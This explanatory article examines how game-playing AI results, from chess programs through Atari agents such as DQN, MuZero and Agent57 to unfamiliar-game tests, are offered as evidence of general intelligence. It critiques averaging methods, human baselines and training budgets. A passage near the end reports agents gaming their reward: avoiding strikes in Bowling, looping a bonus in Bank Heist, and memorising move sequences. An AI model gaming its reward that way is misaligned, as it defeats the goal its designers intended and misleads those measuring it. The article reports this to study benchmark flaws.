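# How game-playing results are used and judged as evidence of progress toward general AI

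## Why are games used to show progress toward general AI?

Game playing is one of the oldest ways of testing artificial intelligence (AI). Computer scientists wrote checkers and chess programs almost as soon as they had computers. Since then, researchers and companies have reported results on Atari video games, the board game Go, online battle games such as Dota 2 and, in 2026, games that no player had seen before. They have often offered these results as evidence that AI is becoming general.

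Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can learn and do roughly the full range of things people can. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) illustrates this range in humans by noting that the same people cook, read, argue, do mathematics and enjoy movies. Definitions of general AI differ, and Plaat considers them even vaguer than definitions of AI.

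An agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions and receives the results. In a video game, the environment is the game, the observation may be the picture on the screen, and the actions are button presses. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, without needing labelled examples of good moves. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which can be positive or negative, and the agent becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to more reward. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

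### What games offer researchers

A game is a small, closed world whose rules define what players can do, when the game ends and who wins. Plaat contrasts this with preparing a meal, performing a dance or falling in love, where the goals and rules are mostly implicit. A program that plays against people or other programs can also earn a rating that compares its skill with theirs. Chess uses the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo based on the results of games between pairs of players. A beginner starts at around 800, an intermediate player has about 1600 and a professional about 2400.

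Games are also easy to repeat at a scale that would be impossible in a real kitchen or hospital. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 system, played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day for weeks during its training.

Human performance at games is easy to measure. Go and chess professionals have published ranks, so a win over one of them is easy to understand. Where no ranking exists, researchers can recruit players. For *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 106 people play short versions of popular digital games. Games also require a wide range of skills. In *Which games are useful for testing artificial general intelligence?*, Togelius (2016) observed that classic board games draw on a rather narrow set of reasoning and planning skills, while video games can add perception, timing, coordination, attention, language and social skills.

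Games also attract public attention, which is a less scientific reason to use them. Mike Cook, a game designer and AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat that a good target has to be a game that non-players have at least heard of and that feels meaningful to beat. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, told The Verge he thought researchers would be doing something else if the public weren't interested in such milestones. Even so, he later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which built the best-known test that uses unfamiliar games.

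Plaat describes the earlier landmarks below, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) continues the history to the present.

- 1949: The mathematician Claude Shannon presents a design for a chess-playing program.
- 1951: Christopher Strachey writes a checkers program that can play a complete game on a computer in Manchester.
- 1959: Arthur Samuel's checkers program improves by adjusting its own method of scoring positions.
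- 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.
- 2013: A neural network at the company DeepMind learns to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen.
- 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one.
- 2019: OpenAI Five beats a team of professionals at Dota 2.
- 2019: DeepMind's AlphaStar beats top players at StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each side sees only part of the map.
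- Spring 2026: The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces unfamiliar games without instructions; people can solve all of them, and leading AI systems score below 1%.
- September 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes close to the maximum score on those games.

### From a score to general intelligence

Anyone who offers a game result as a sign of general AI relies, openly or not, on a chain of four steps:

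1. A system got this score.
2. The score reflects an ability, such as planning or learning quickly.
3. The ability extends beyond these games.
4. So AI is closer to general intelligence.

Each step needs evidence of its own, and a weak one cannot borrow strength from the others.

Game scores need careful interpretation because they can depend on the harness, the software around a model that sets what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 99.9% and 62.7% for the same model because the testers ran it with two different harnesses.

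A game score may not reflect the ability people infer from it. Noam Brown, then a researcher at Meta, gave VentureBeat the example of Counter-Strike, a team shooting game that seems to require cooperation, long-term planning and decisions under uncertainty. Simple programs have been beating people at it since the 1990s, largely because they have fast reflexes and accurate aim, so their wins were not evidence of planning.

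Most of the dispute is about whether results extend beyond the games, partly because people mean different things by this. Luo and colleagues argue that playing one game well and transferring to another are separate achievements, and they distinguish between reusing a training method and reusing a trained system. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same training settings, but it learned a separate model for each task. A trained system, by contrast, may play several games with the same weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training). Playing a game that was absent from training is a further test. "It works on many games" can describe any of these results, but only success at a game absent from training gives much evidence of how a system would cope with something new.

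Any conclusion about general intelligence drawn from game results depends on how one defines general intelligence and how much of it the games cover. For example, a program could play every board game ever invented and still be unable to follow a conversation.

### Chess: a real victory that stayed in chess

Chess is the standard example of how the case for using games as evidence of progress toward general AI can start well and then fail. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on chess, and he replied that chess was the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists did much of their early work on drosophila, a fruit fly, because it was a convenient way to study heredity in general.

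Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces how chess came to be used to show progress in AI. Shannon chose it because its moves and goal were sharply defined and because it was neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. He also reasoned that, since people generally held that chess requires thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote with William Chase in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The Computer History Museum traces this view to a philosophical tradition, inherited by the field's pioneers, that ranked logic, mathematics and problem-solving above bodily, emotional and social forms of intelligence.

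The programs came to play in a way that had little to do with that picture. In principle, a computer could play perfect chess by listing every possible sequence of moves and working backward from the endings. Ensmenger gives an average of 84 turns in a game and 38 legal moves at each, which makes the number of sequences more than 130 digits long, so no computer will ever finish the list. Programs therefore look ahead as far as time allows and estimate how good each resulting position is, using rules of thumb such as which side has more pieces, which has more legal moves, and who controls the centre. Working back from these estimates, the program picks the move that leaves it best off, assuming the opponent always gives the best reply. This procedure, called minimax, is simple, and it improves as computers get faster.

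Deep Blue, which used this design, beat Kasparov by playing chess extremely well, but counting pieces and looking ahead is no use for reading a newspaper. It extended to only some other board games. Plaat notes that the same techniques often work in checkers and in shogi (Japanese chess), where counting pieces is also a good guide. Go programs needed different methods to get beyond amateur level, because a typical position offers about 250 moves and nobody found a quick rule for judging who is ahead.

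John McCarthy, who helped found the field, complained in a remark included in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* that chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding. He wrote that competition and commerce had pushed the science aside, as if geneticists had organised fruit fly races and bred flies to win them. Ensmenger similarly writes of the whole programme that "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared". Both judge chess as a way of learning about intelligence, and on that measure their case is strong. But work on a single game can still produce something of general value. Togelius, who is critical of single-game benchmarks, gives the example of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that samples possible continuations instead of checking them all, which researchers invented for Go and then used well beyond that game.

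### What is hard for people

According to Plaat, many able people expected more from chess because skill at the game is a sign of broader ability in humans. A person who plays at master level has studied for years and is probably good at other things that take memory and concentration. When a machine does something that would require a very clever person, we assume that it will do well elsewhere, as a person would.

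Richard Socher, the founder of the search company You.com and formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, made this the centre of his objection when he spoke to VentureBeat in 2022. He said people get excited about game results because they have played the games, know how hard they are, and assume that what is hard for humans must be hard for computers. He compared this to being impressed that a computer can multiply very large numbers. He said that AI that mastered chess "just got good at chess", and that the systems that followed had created little value outside the games they played. He granted that games had given researchers some interesting new ideas.

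He also said that a game, unlike the real world, can generate as much practice as a program needs. This weakens the comparison with people even when the program scores higher. A Dota 2 program trained on 180 years of play a day, while a human player might have ten years of experience in total.

Defenders of game research mostly do not deny this. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told VentureBeat in 2018 that games were a convenient proving ground for algorithms that the company meant to apply to real problems, and he called systems like AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, a stepping stone to general AI. Unlike the claim Socher attacks, this one is about the method rather than the player, so the evidence for it has to show that the method later worked outside games. Brown took a middle position, that a game is a good benchmark if playing it well requires techniques that are harder for machines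 than for people, such as communication and fast adaptation.

Socher's objection therefore applies most strongly to famous games that a system can practise without limit, and much less to tests in which the system plays a game for the first time.

### General video game playing as an exam

*General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI* (Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2015) proposed a test of that sort to replace the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in a text conversation. Chatbots of the time did well in Turing test contests by using scripted tricks. The contests also needed human judges, which made them too slow and expensive for training, and they gave little indication of how far a failing program fell short of human conversation.

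In their proposal, a program would play a diverse set of video games that the organisers had not announced in advance. It would receive only the picture and sound, and act only through simulated versions of the controls that people use. Existing competitions in general game playing gave programs an exact formal description of each game, which let them calculate the consequences of a move before making it. Human players have no such description and must work out what the game is about and which sights and sounds mean they are making progress. The organisers would rank the program against people on every game and average the ranks. The program would reach human-level performance if its average rank was better than that of half the human players.

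The argument that passing would take something like general intelligence depends on the variety of the games. Text adventures require language, puzzle games require creative thinking, trivia games require knowledge, and role-playing games require navigation and some grasp of social situations. If the organisers pick at random from a huge and varied library, a programmer cannot write a special trick for each game. To keep the test useful while programs were still weak, Lehman and Miikkulainen also suggested starting with games for young children, or telling the program its score directly so that it would not have to infer whether it was making progress.

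They warned that if their sub-competitions were too easy or too specialised, the same thing could happen as with chess. Experts had once believed that human-level chess would need human-level AI, but researchers then found a brute-force solution that had little to do with general AI.

The proposal fixes much of what went wrong with chess, because the test itself includes other games. But its scoring rule would let a program do well overall while playing many of the games badly. A program that competed against 100 people, coming first on 60% of the games and last on the rest, would have an average rank of 41 out of 101, which is in the better half. Requiring a minimum standard on each game would prevent this.

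A second difficulty, which has grown since 2015, is that a model may have already encountered the games in its training data, which AI companies do not disclose. Lehman and Miikkulainen counted the large library of existing games as a practical advantage, but Ying and colleagues list it among the obstacles because of this risk, which they call contamination. They propose rebuilding popular games in new versions and keeping most of them private. They also make a broader case for games than Lehman and Miikkulainen do. They argue that people design games as small-scale versions of real activities, so the space of all games that people could invent and enjoy should cover nearly every human skill. This is plausible for planning or navigation but harder to believe of raising a child, and playing a game about an activity is not the same as doing it.

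Togelius and his colleagues proposed a stricter version in 2026, which Popular Science describes in *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. Their version requires a model to win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without earlier training on any of them, in roughly the time a human would need. Lehman and Miikkulainen had asked for efficient play but set no limit on practice. For software to run their test, they could point to the existing Arcade Learning Environment, which lets AI agents play Atari 2600 games and records their scores.

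## How does an Atari benchmark turn game scores into a claim about general ability?

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced free software for measuring general competency, the paper's term for how well one method handles many tasks without being tailored to each. The software, known as ALE, is built on an existing emulator, a program that imitates the hardware of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977.

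They argued that a fair test of this needs tasks that vary enough to support a claim of generality and that resemble situations an agent might face in practice. Someone other than the experimenters should have made the tasks, because researchers who design their own tests may favour their own methods. Atari games meet these conditions fairly well. Designers made more than 500 of them for human players, in many genres. The console is also so simple, with only 128 bytes of working memory, that a modern computer can run the games up to a hundred times faster than normal.

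### The original test

An agent in the ALE receives the game screen as a colour image, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, 60 times per second of play. It chooses one of 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button. The reward is usually the change in the game's score since the previous frame, so shooting an alien that adds 30 points gives a reward of 30. The software also signals when the game is over. Agents would normally get less help in Lehman and Miikkulainen's proposed exam.

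Bellemare and colleagues borrowed a rule from the rest of machine learning, that a system should not be tested on the data that trained it, because doing so can badly overstate its performance. They proposed that researchers tune a method on a few games and then test it on others, ideally once, with no changes afterwards. They did this themselves with several simple learning methods, tuning on five games, including Space Invaders and Seaquest, and testing on 50 others drawn at random from 123 suitable titles.

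The learning agents beat crude strategies, such as pressing buttons at random or holding one down, in 40 of the 55 games. No method did well in every game. One, which tried to detect objects on the screen, performed reasonably on the five games used for tuning but much worse on the unseen ones. Testing only on the tuning games would have missed this weakness.

The researchers chose their settings without using the 50 test games, but an agent still practised each game for 5,000 rounds before being measured over another 500. Success on this test is therefore evidence that the training method works across many games, not that any one trained agent does. The same limit applies to the famous Atari results that followed.

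### How DQN learns a game

Earlier Atari agents mostly relied on features that researchers had designed by hand, such as which colours appeared in which part of the screen. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN), to play directly from the pixels. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games they tried and an expert human player on three. Plaat considers learning to act from raw pixels, without hand-designed features, a major achievement.

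DQN uses Q-learning, an older method for estimating how good each action is. The quantity Q(s, a) is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Rewards that come later count for slightly less: each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, γ, which is 0.99 in the standard settings. If the estimates were perfect, the value of an action would equal, on average, the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation:

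Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and "max" picks the highest value among the actions a′ available there. This is a form of the Bellman equation.

The network starts with random weights, so the two sides of the equation do not match. For each move, the program treats the right-hand side as a target, y, and changes the weights slightly to shrink the squared difference (y − Q(s, a))².

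In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the network's estimate of the value of moving left is 2.5. The move breaks a brick, which brings a reward of 1, and the network's estimate for the best action on the next screen is 3. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, so the update raises the estimate of 2.5 a little. Over millions of updates, the estimates also rise for the earlier moves that made scoring possible.

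The whole procedure runs as a loop:

1. The program shrinks the last four screens to grey images of 84 by 84 pixels and feeds them to the network together. A single image would not show which way the ball is moving.
2. The network outputs one estimate for each available action.
3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one, which lets it discover things it would not otherwise try. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
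4. The agent repeats the chosen action for a few frames, and the program stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation.
5. The program draws 32 stored moves at random and updates the network on them.

The store in the last two steps is the replay memory, which keeps the most recent million entries. Researchers had mostly avoided combining Q-learning with neural networks because the estimates could become unstable. One cause is that consecutive screens are almost identical. Another is that the network's current choices affect which screens it trains on next, so if it favors moving left, it will train mostly on screens from the left-hand side. Training on old moves drawn at random reduces both problems. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN performed far worse when DeepMind switched replay off.

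DeepMind added a second safeguard in the version it published in *Nature* in 2015, by which time it belonged to Google. The target y depends on the network's own estimates, so every update to the network also moves the target. The 2015 version therefore keeps a frozen copy, the target network, and uses it to compute the target. With θ⁻ standing for the weights of the frozen copy, the formula becomes:

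y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

The program replaces the frozen copy with the current network at intervals. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a follow-up with the same network design, the interval was 10,000 steps.

### One method and 49 networks

The *Nature* version played 49 games. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, it outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's level on more than half of the 49. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced behind the bricks and knocked them out from there.

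DeepMind used the same network design, learning algorithm and settings for every game. It had picked the settings through informal trials on five games, so the other 44 tested the method on games that had not influenced that choice, much as Bellemare and colleagues had planned. Scores differ enormously in scale between games, so during training the program counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. This helped make common settings possible, but it meant the agent could not tell a large gain from a small one.

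DeepMind trained a new network for each game, starting from random weights and using 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. The network that played Breakout, for example, had no training on Pong. "DQN plays 49 games" therefore describes 49 separate players trained by the same method, none of which was general. A person who has already played 48 Atari games starts the next one knowing that enemies usually kill you and that keys open doors, whereas each DQN network had to learn its game without experience of any other.

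### The human-normalised score

A score of 400 is superb in Breakout and barely better than random in Ms. Pac-Man, so raw scores cannot be averaged across games. Bellemare and colleagues had proposed rescaling each game's scores to a common range. DeepMind set the bottom of the range at random play and the top at the score of its professional tester:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

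Random play is thus 0% and the tester is 100%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN is 399.5 points above random play and the tester is 30.1 points above it, so DQN's score is 399.5 ÷ 30.1, or about 1,327%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reprints the figures for all 49 games, including these:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised |
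|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 15,693.4 | 2,311.0 | 13% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,366.7 | 0 | 0% |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps and must make a long series of correct moves to score the first points. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never scores. Until it does, every reward is zero, so the Q-learning formula gives it no basis for preferring one action to another.

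Across the 49 games, DQN beat the tester on 23 and scored below 10% on five. The median score is 94%, but the mean is 241% because a few games, such as Breakout, raise it. A headline such as "more than twice human level" would match the mean but describe few of the games.

The percentage also depends on which human score is used. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses a reference table that puts the human Breakout score at 30.5, which would put the same DQN score at 1,387%. Bellemare and colleagues warned about human scores from the start, because people often play without trying to maximise points and bring knowledge that an agent lacks. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) adds that the usual human scores fall well short of what people can achieve.

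### MuZero: planning without the rules

Researchers soon added eight games to the original 49, and these 57 became the standard set. By 2019 the best agents scored far above the human tester on most of them.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, approached the problem differently from DQN. DQN estimates which action is good without predicting what will happen next. Chess programs do look ahead, but they need the exact rules for that, and an Atari agent does not have them. DeepMind's MuZero learns a substitute for the rules. It has three parts:

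- The first turns the screen into an internal state, which is a set of numbers.
- The second takes that state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state.
- The third estimates which actions look promising in a given state and how much reward lies ahead.

MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search to try out sequences of actions internally before it moves. Training only pushes its internal states to be useful for predicting rewards, good actions and future value, so they do not have to resemble the game's screens.

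MuZero reached a median human-normalized score of 2,041% on the 57 games after 20 billion frames of each. It also matched AlphaZero, which is given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. The method was more general than earlier ones, because the best methods for board games and for video games had been different until then, but it still had to be trained separately for each game. Search during play also mattered much less in Atari than in Go. MuZero played the Atari games well even when it chose its moves without any real search, so its scores there are not good evidence of planning during play.

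### Agent57: every game above the human baseline

MuZero beat the human tester on 51 of the 57 games and learned almost nothing on some of the others. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) built Agent57 to fix those failures, which had two main causes.

One difficulty was exploration, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Agent57 gives itself an extra reward for reaching situations that are new to it, so it can learn before it scores any points. The total reward is the game's reward plus β times this novelty reward, where β sets how much weight novelty gets.

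The other problem was delayed reward. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time, but the result appears only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value, so an early mistake has almost no effect on learning. With a factor of 0.9999, it counts for about 90%. But when Badia and colleagues used the higher discount factor in every game, learning became very unstable.

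Agent57 therefore learns 32 ways of playing at once, each with its own β and discount factor. A controller tries them out and increasingly picks those that score well in the current game. This let the agent adapt its behaviour to each game while its settings stayed the same across all 57. It beat the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play, to beat it on the last game, Skiing.

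Whether MuZero or Agent57 was more general depends on how their scores are averaged. MuZero had the higher mean, 5,662% against 4,766%, helped by a score of 27,469% in Beam Rider. In Skiing, even perfect play would give only about 108%, because the human tester was already close to the best possible time. Badia and colleagues preferred to cap each game at 100% before averaging, so that a huge score in one game cannot make up for a failure in another. The capped average is the better basis for a claim about generality, and on it Agent57 scored 100% and MuZero 90%.

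By this time the original plan of testing on unseen games had largely disappeared. Researchers had been publishing results on all 57 games for years, and Badia and colleagues designed their improvements to fix failures on particular games, including Skiing, Solaris and Surround. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) had already found that research groups were evaluating their agents in increasingly different ways. Agent57 showed that one method could cover a large, fixed and familiar set of games. That result is weaker evidence of how the method would do on a 58th game than a result on games its designers had never studied would be.

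### Learning from two hours of play

Sample efficiency is how little experience of a task a system needs to reach a given skill. An agent that needs 41 years of play to learn the Atari game Skiing is far less sample-efficient than a person, and the early Atari agents were also very poor on this measure.

The usual test is Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames per game, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) puts at 1.85 hours of play. This makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human testers had also practised each game for about two hours. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) adapted MuZero for this test, and the median score of the resulting agent, EfficientZero, was above the human level.

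*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents MEME, a successor to Agent57 that needs about 390 million frames to pass the human baseline on all 57 games. In Asterix, Agent57 scored about 2,800 points after a billion frames and 763,000 after 90 billion, while MEME scored 862,000 after 200 million. Long training still helped in some games, such as Alien, where Agent57's final score was three times what MEME reached after a billion frames.

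| Agent | Frames per game | Equivalent play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 38 days | Above the human on 23 of 49 games |
| MuZero (2019) | 20 billion | 10.6 years | Above the human on 51 of 57 |
| Agent57 (2020) | 78 billion | 41 years | Above the human on all 57 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 400,000 | 1.85 hours | Median above the human on 26 games |
| MEME (2022) | 390 million | 75 days | Above the human on all 57 |

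Of these results, EfficientZero's is the closest to what people usually mean by learning quickly. But it covers fewer games, and the 26 do not include Montezuma's Revenge or Skiing. Learning from less play also does not necessarily take less computing. EMERALD, the agent in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, takes 17 hours on one graphics processor to learn from 1.85 hours of Breakout, and another agent takes 75 hours. Such agents typically use their short experience to build a world model, a network that predicts how the game will respond, and then practise at length inside it.

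### What the researchers claimed

Bellemare and colleagues made a modest claim for Atari, calling general competence across its games an achievable stepping stone towards general AI. If agents mastered the Atari 2600, researchers could move to the Commodore 64, then the Nintendo, and eventually current consoles, each a little closer to the complexity of the real world.

Kumaran and Hassabis of DeepMind described DQN as the first demonstration of "a general purpose learning agent" that could handle a wide variety of challenging tasks. That description is fair if "general purpose" applies to the learning method and "tasks" means Atari games. They also hoped that this kind of technology would one day let a person ask Google's app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe, and that it would help with research in climate science and medicine. A score in Breakout is no evidence that it could plan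 the trip, which involves language, other people's timetables and a goal that nobody has expressed as a score.

DeepMind's public claim for Agent57 was broader than the one in its paper. In the paper, Badia and colleagues called it the most general Atari57 agent, which the capped scores support. They added that it "by no means marks the end of Atari research", since it needed so much data and was still far from the best possible score in some games. The journalist Thor Benson, in *A.I. can now beat every title of this iconic 1977 video game*, quoted DeepMind as saying that it had built "a more generally intelligent agent". That goes beyond the result, because Agent57 did better than its predecessors on the hardest games of a familiar set and nobody had tested it on anything else.

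### Atari research in 2025 and 2026

Atari is now mostly a laboratory tool. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) still rank the ALE as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. They consider it "far from being solved" despite the superhuman averages, partly because agents often fail when researchers make small changes to a game. They have rewritten more than 45 of the games to run directly on graphics processors, so an agent can train for 100 million steps on one processor in less than an hour instead of many hours.

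Work on sample efficiency also continues. *From Observations to Events* (2026) compares new world-model agents with older ones on Atari 100k, using the same human-normalised scoring. *Physical Atari* (2026) presents a platform for reinforcement learning on robots, which have to learn in real time and cannot speed up the game.

Researchers are still working on the games that DQN failed at. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, study the ten that Badia and colleagues identified as the most challenging. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns from a single stream of play, while Agent57 collected experience from many copies of a game at once. Wayfarer also learns skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder, and can choose a whole skill as one decision. It finds these skills without using the game's score. One of its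 networks learns which situations tend to occur close together in time, and the agent then rewards itself for travelling between regions that are hard to reach from each other.

Wayfarer has the best results of any single-stream agent on the ten games, using the same settings for every game, and its largest gains are in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Lintunen and Machado also found that skills learned in one part of an environment worked in parts the agent had not yet visited. DQN's scores did not measure this kind of reuse, though it is much more limited than carrying a skill over to a different game.

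## What can an Atari score hide?

Suppose an agent plays five games and gets human-normalised scores of 1,300%, 200%, 90%, 40% and 0%, where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The mean is 326%, more than three times human level, but the median, or middle score, is 90%, just short of human level. The agent's developers could truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second. The agent beats the human at two of the five games and does no better than random play at one.

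One game supplies most of this mean. If the agent doubled its best score, the mean would rise to 586% without any improvement in the other four games. By contrast, an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. According to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, researchers can also raise the median by tuning a method for the games near the middle. Capping each game at 100% before averaging, as Badia and colleagues did for Agent57, gives this agent 66%, but the capped mean no longer shows how well the agent does on its best games.

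The choice of games matters too. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, compared DQN with Rainbow, a later agent that combines six improvements to DQN. The better performer depended on the Atari games he included. A research group that reports only some games can therefore favour its own method, even without meaning to.

### Who was the human?

The 100% mark is the score of a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Researchers describe this person in very different ways. Agarwal and colleagues refer to an average human, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "expert", and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) uses "beginner".

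The choice of tester scores can also matter far more than it did for DQN's Breakout score. In Ms. Pac-Man, DQN is at 13% of human level if the tester scored 15,693 points, as in DeepMind's *Nature* figures, but at 30% if the tester scored 6,952, as in the table in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*.

Toromanoff and colleagues found world records online for 58 games. On the usual scale, where random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%, the median record is about 4,400% and the mean is 99,300%. They then rescaled the scores so that each game's record was 100%. In a game with a 4,400% record, an agent at 200% on the usual scale is at only about 4.5% on the new one. Rainbow's median fell similarly, from about 200% to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games.

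Later agents have closed part of the gap. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a median of 44% of the world record for Agent57 and 65% for another agent, LBC, whose mean on the usual scale is 11,236%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* reports a mean of 126% of the record for Agent57, but it also counts at least 35 records that none of the agents it covers had broken.

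Time limits explain little of the gap between Rainbow's scores and human records. Record holders played for hours at a sitting, while researchers usually stopped an agent's game after 30 minutes, or after only five. The limit matters a great deal in easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies and its score grows with time. But when Toromanoff and colleagues removed it, Rainbow's median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8% of the record under their stricter test rules.

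Some of the gap came from agents pursuing points in ways no good player would. In Bowling, the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time, because its training counted every gain as +1, however large. In Bank Heist, the agent found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and collected it repeatedly until time ran out. Machado and colleagues had already warned about such loops, and for this reason did not think a higher score was necessarily a sign of progress in AI.

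The world record is the better standard for judging whether an agent is superhuman, since chess and Go developers tested their programs against champions. The tester's score is more useful for judging how quickly an agent learns, but only if the agent gets a similar amount of practice.

### Memorised moves

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the first versions of the ALE did not add one. A game always started in the same state, and the same button presses at the same moments always produced the same result. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

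Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. It records the sequences of moves it has tried and the points they earned, repeats the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier test, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Sticky actions make it harder for an agent to score well by replaying a memorised sequence of moves. On every frame, there is a 25% chance that the software repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. If a memorised sequence changes buttons 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After a late move, the rest of the sequence no longer fits what is happening in the game, while an agent that responds to the screen can adjust.

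They then trained the Brute and DQN on five games for 50 million frames each, with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

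Without randomness, the Brute beat DQN at Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's scores changed by 11% at most. This is good evidence that DQN was responding to what was on the screen.

Other researchers had tried simpler forms of randomness. DeepMind began each test game with up to 30 frames of doing nothing, which varies the starting point but leaves the rest of the game predictable, so methods like the Brute still do well. Another approach replaces some of the agent's moves with random ones, but in Q*bert a single wrong hop can send the player off the pyramid, so the agent may lose a life because of a move it didn't choose. With sticky actions, it can usually switch to a different move in time.

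Such rules can change a score nearly as much as a better method can. Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow with sticky actions, with all 18 joystick actions available and without a signal for each lost life. Its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the world record. That drop is nearly as large as the difference they measured between Rainbow and DQN under the same rules.

### Two hours and 53 years

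The tester practiced each game for two hours, or about 432,000 frames. DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, about 460 times as many, and Agent57's training budget was 100 billion, about 230,000 times as many. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* equates Agent57's budget to 52.7 years of continuous play, longer than Atari games had existed. Agent57 started afresh on each game, so its practice on all 57 adds up to about 3,000 years.

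A published score doesn't show how much practice the agent had unless the frame count appears beside it. An agent that reaches 150% of the human tester's score after 3,000 times as much practice may play impressively, but it learns slowly. The review proposes limiting agents to 200 million frames per game, the amount DQN had.

### Luck in training

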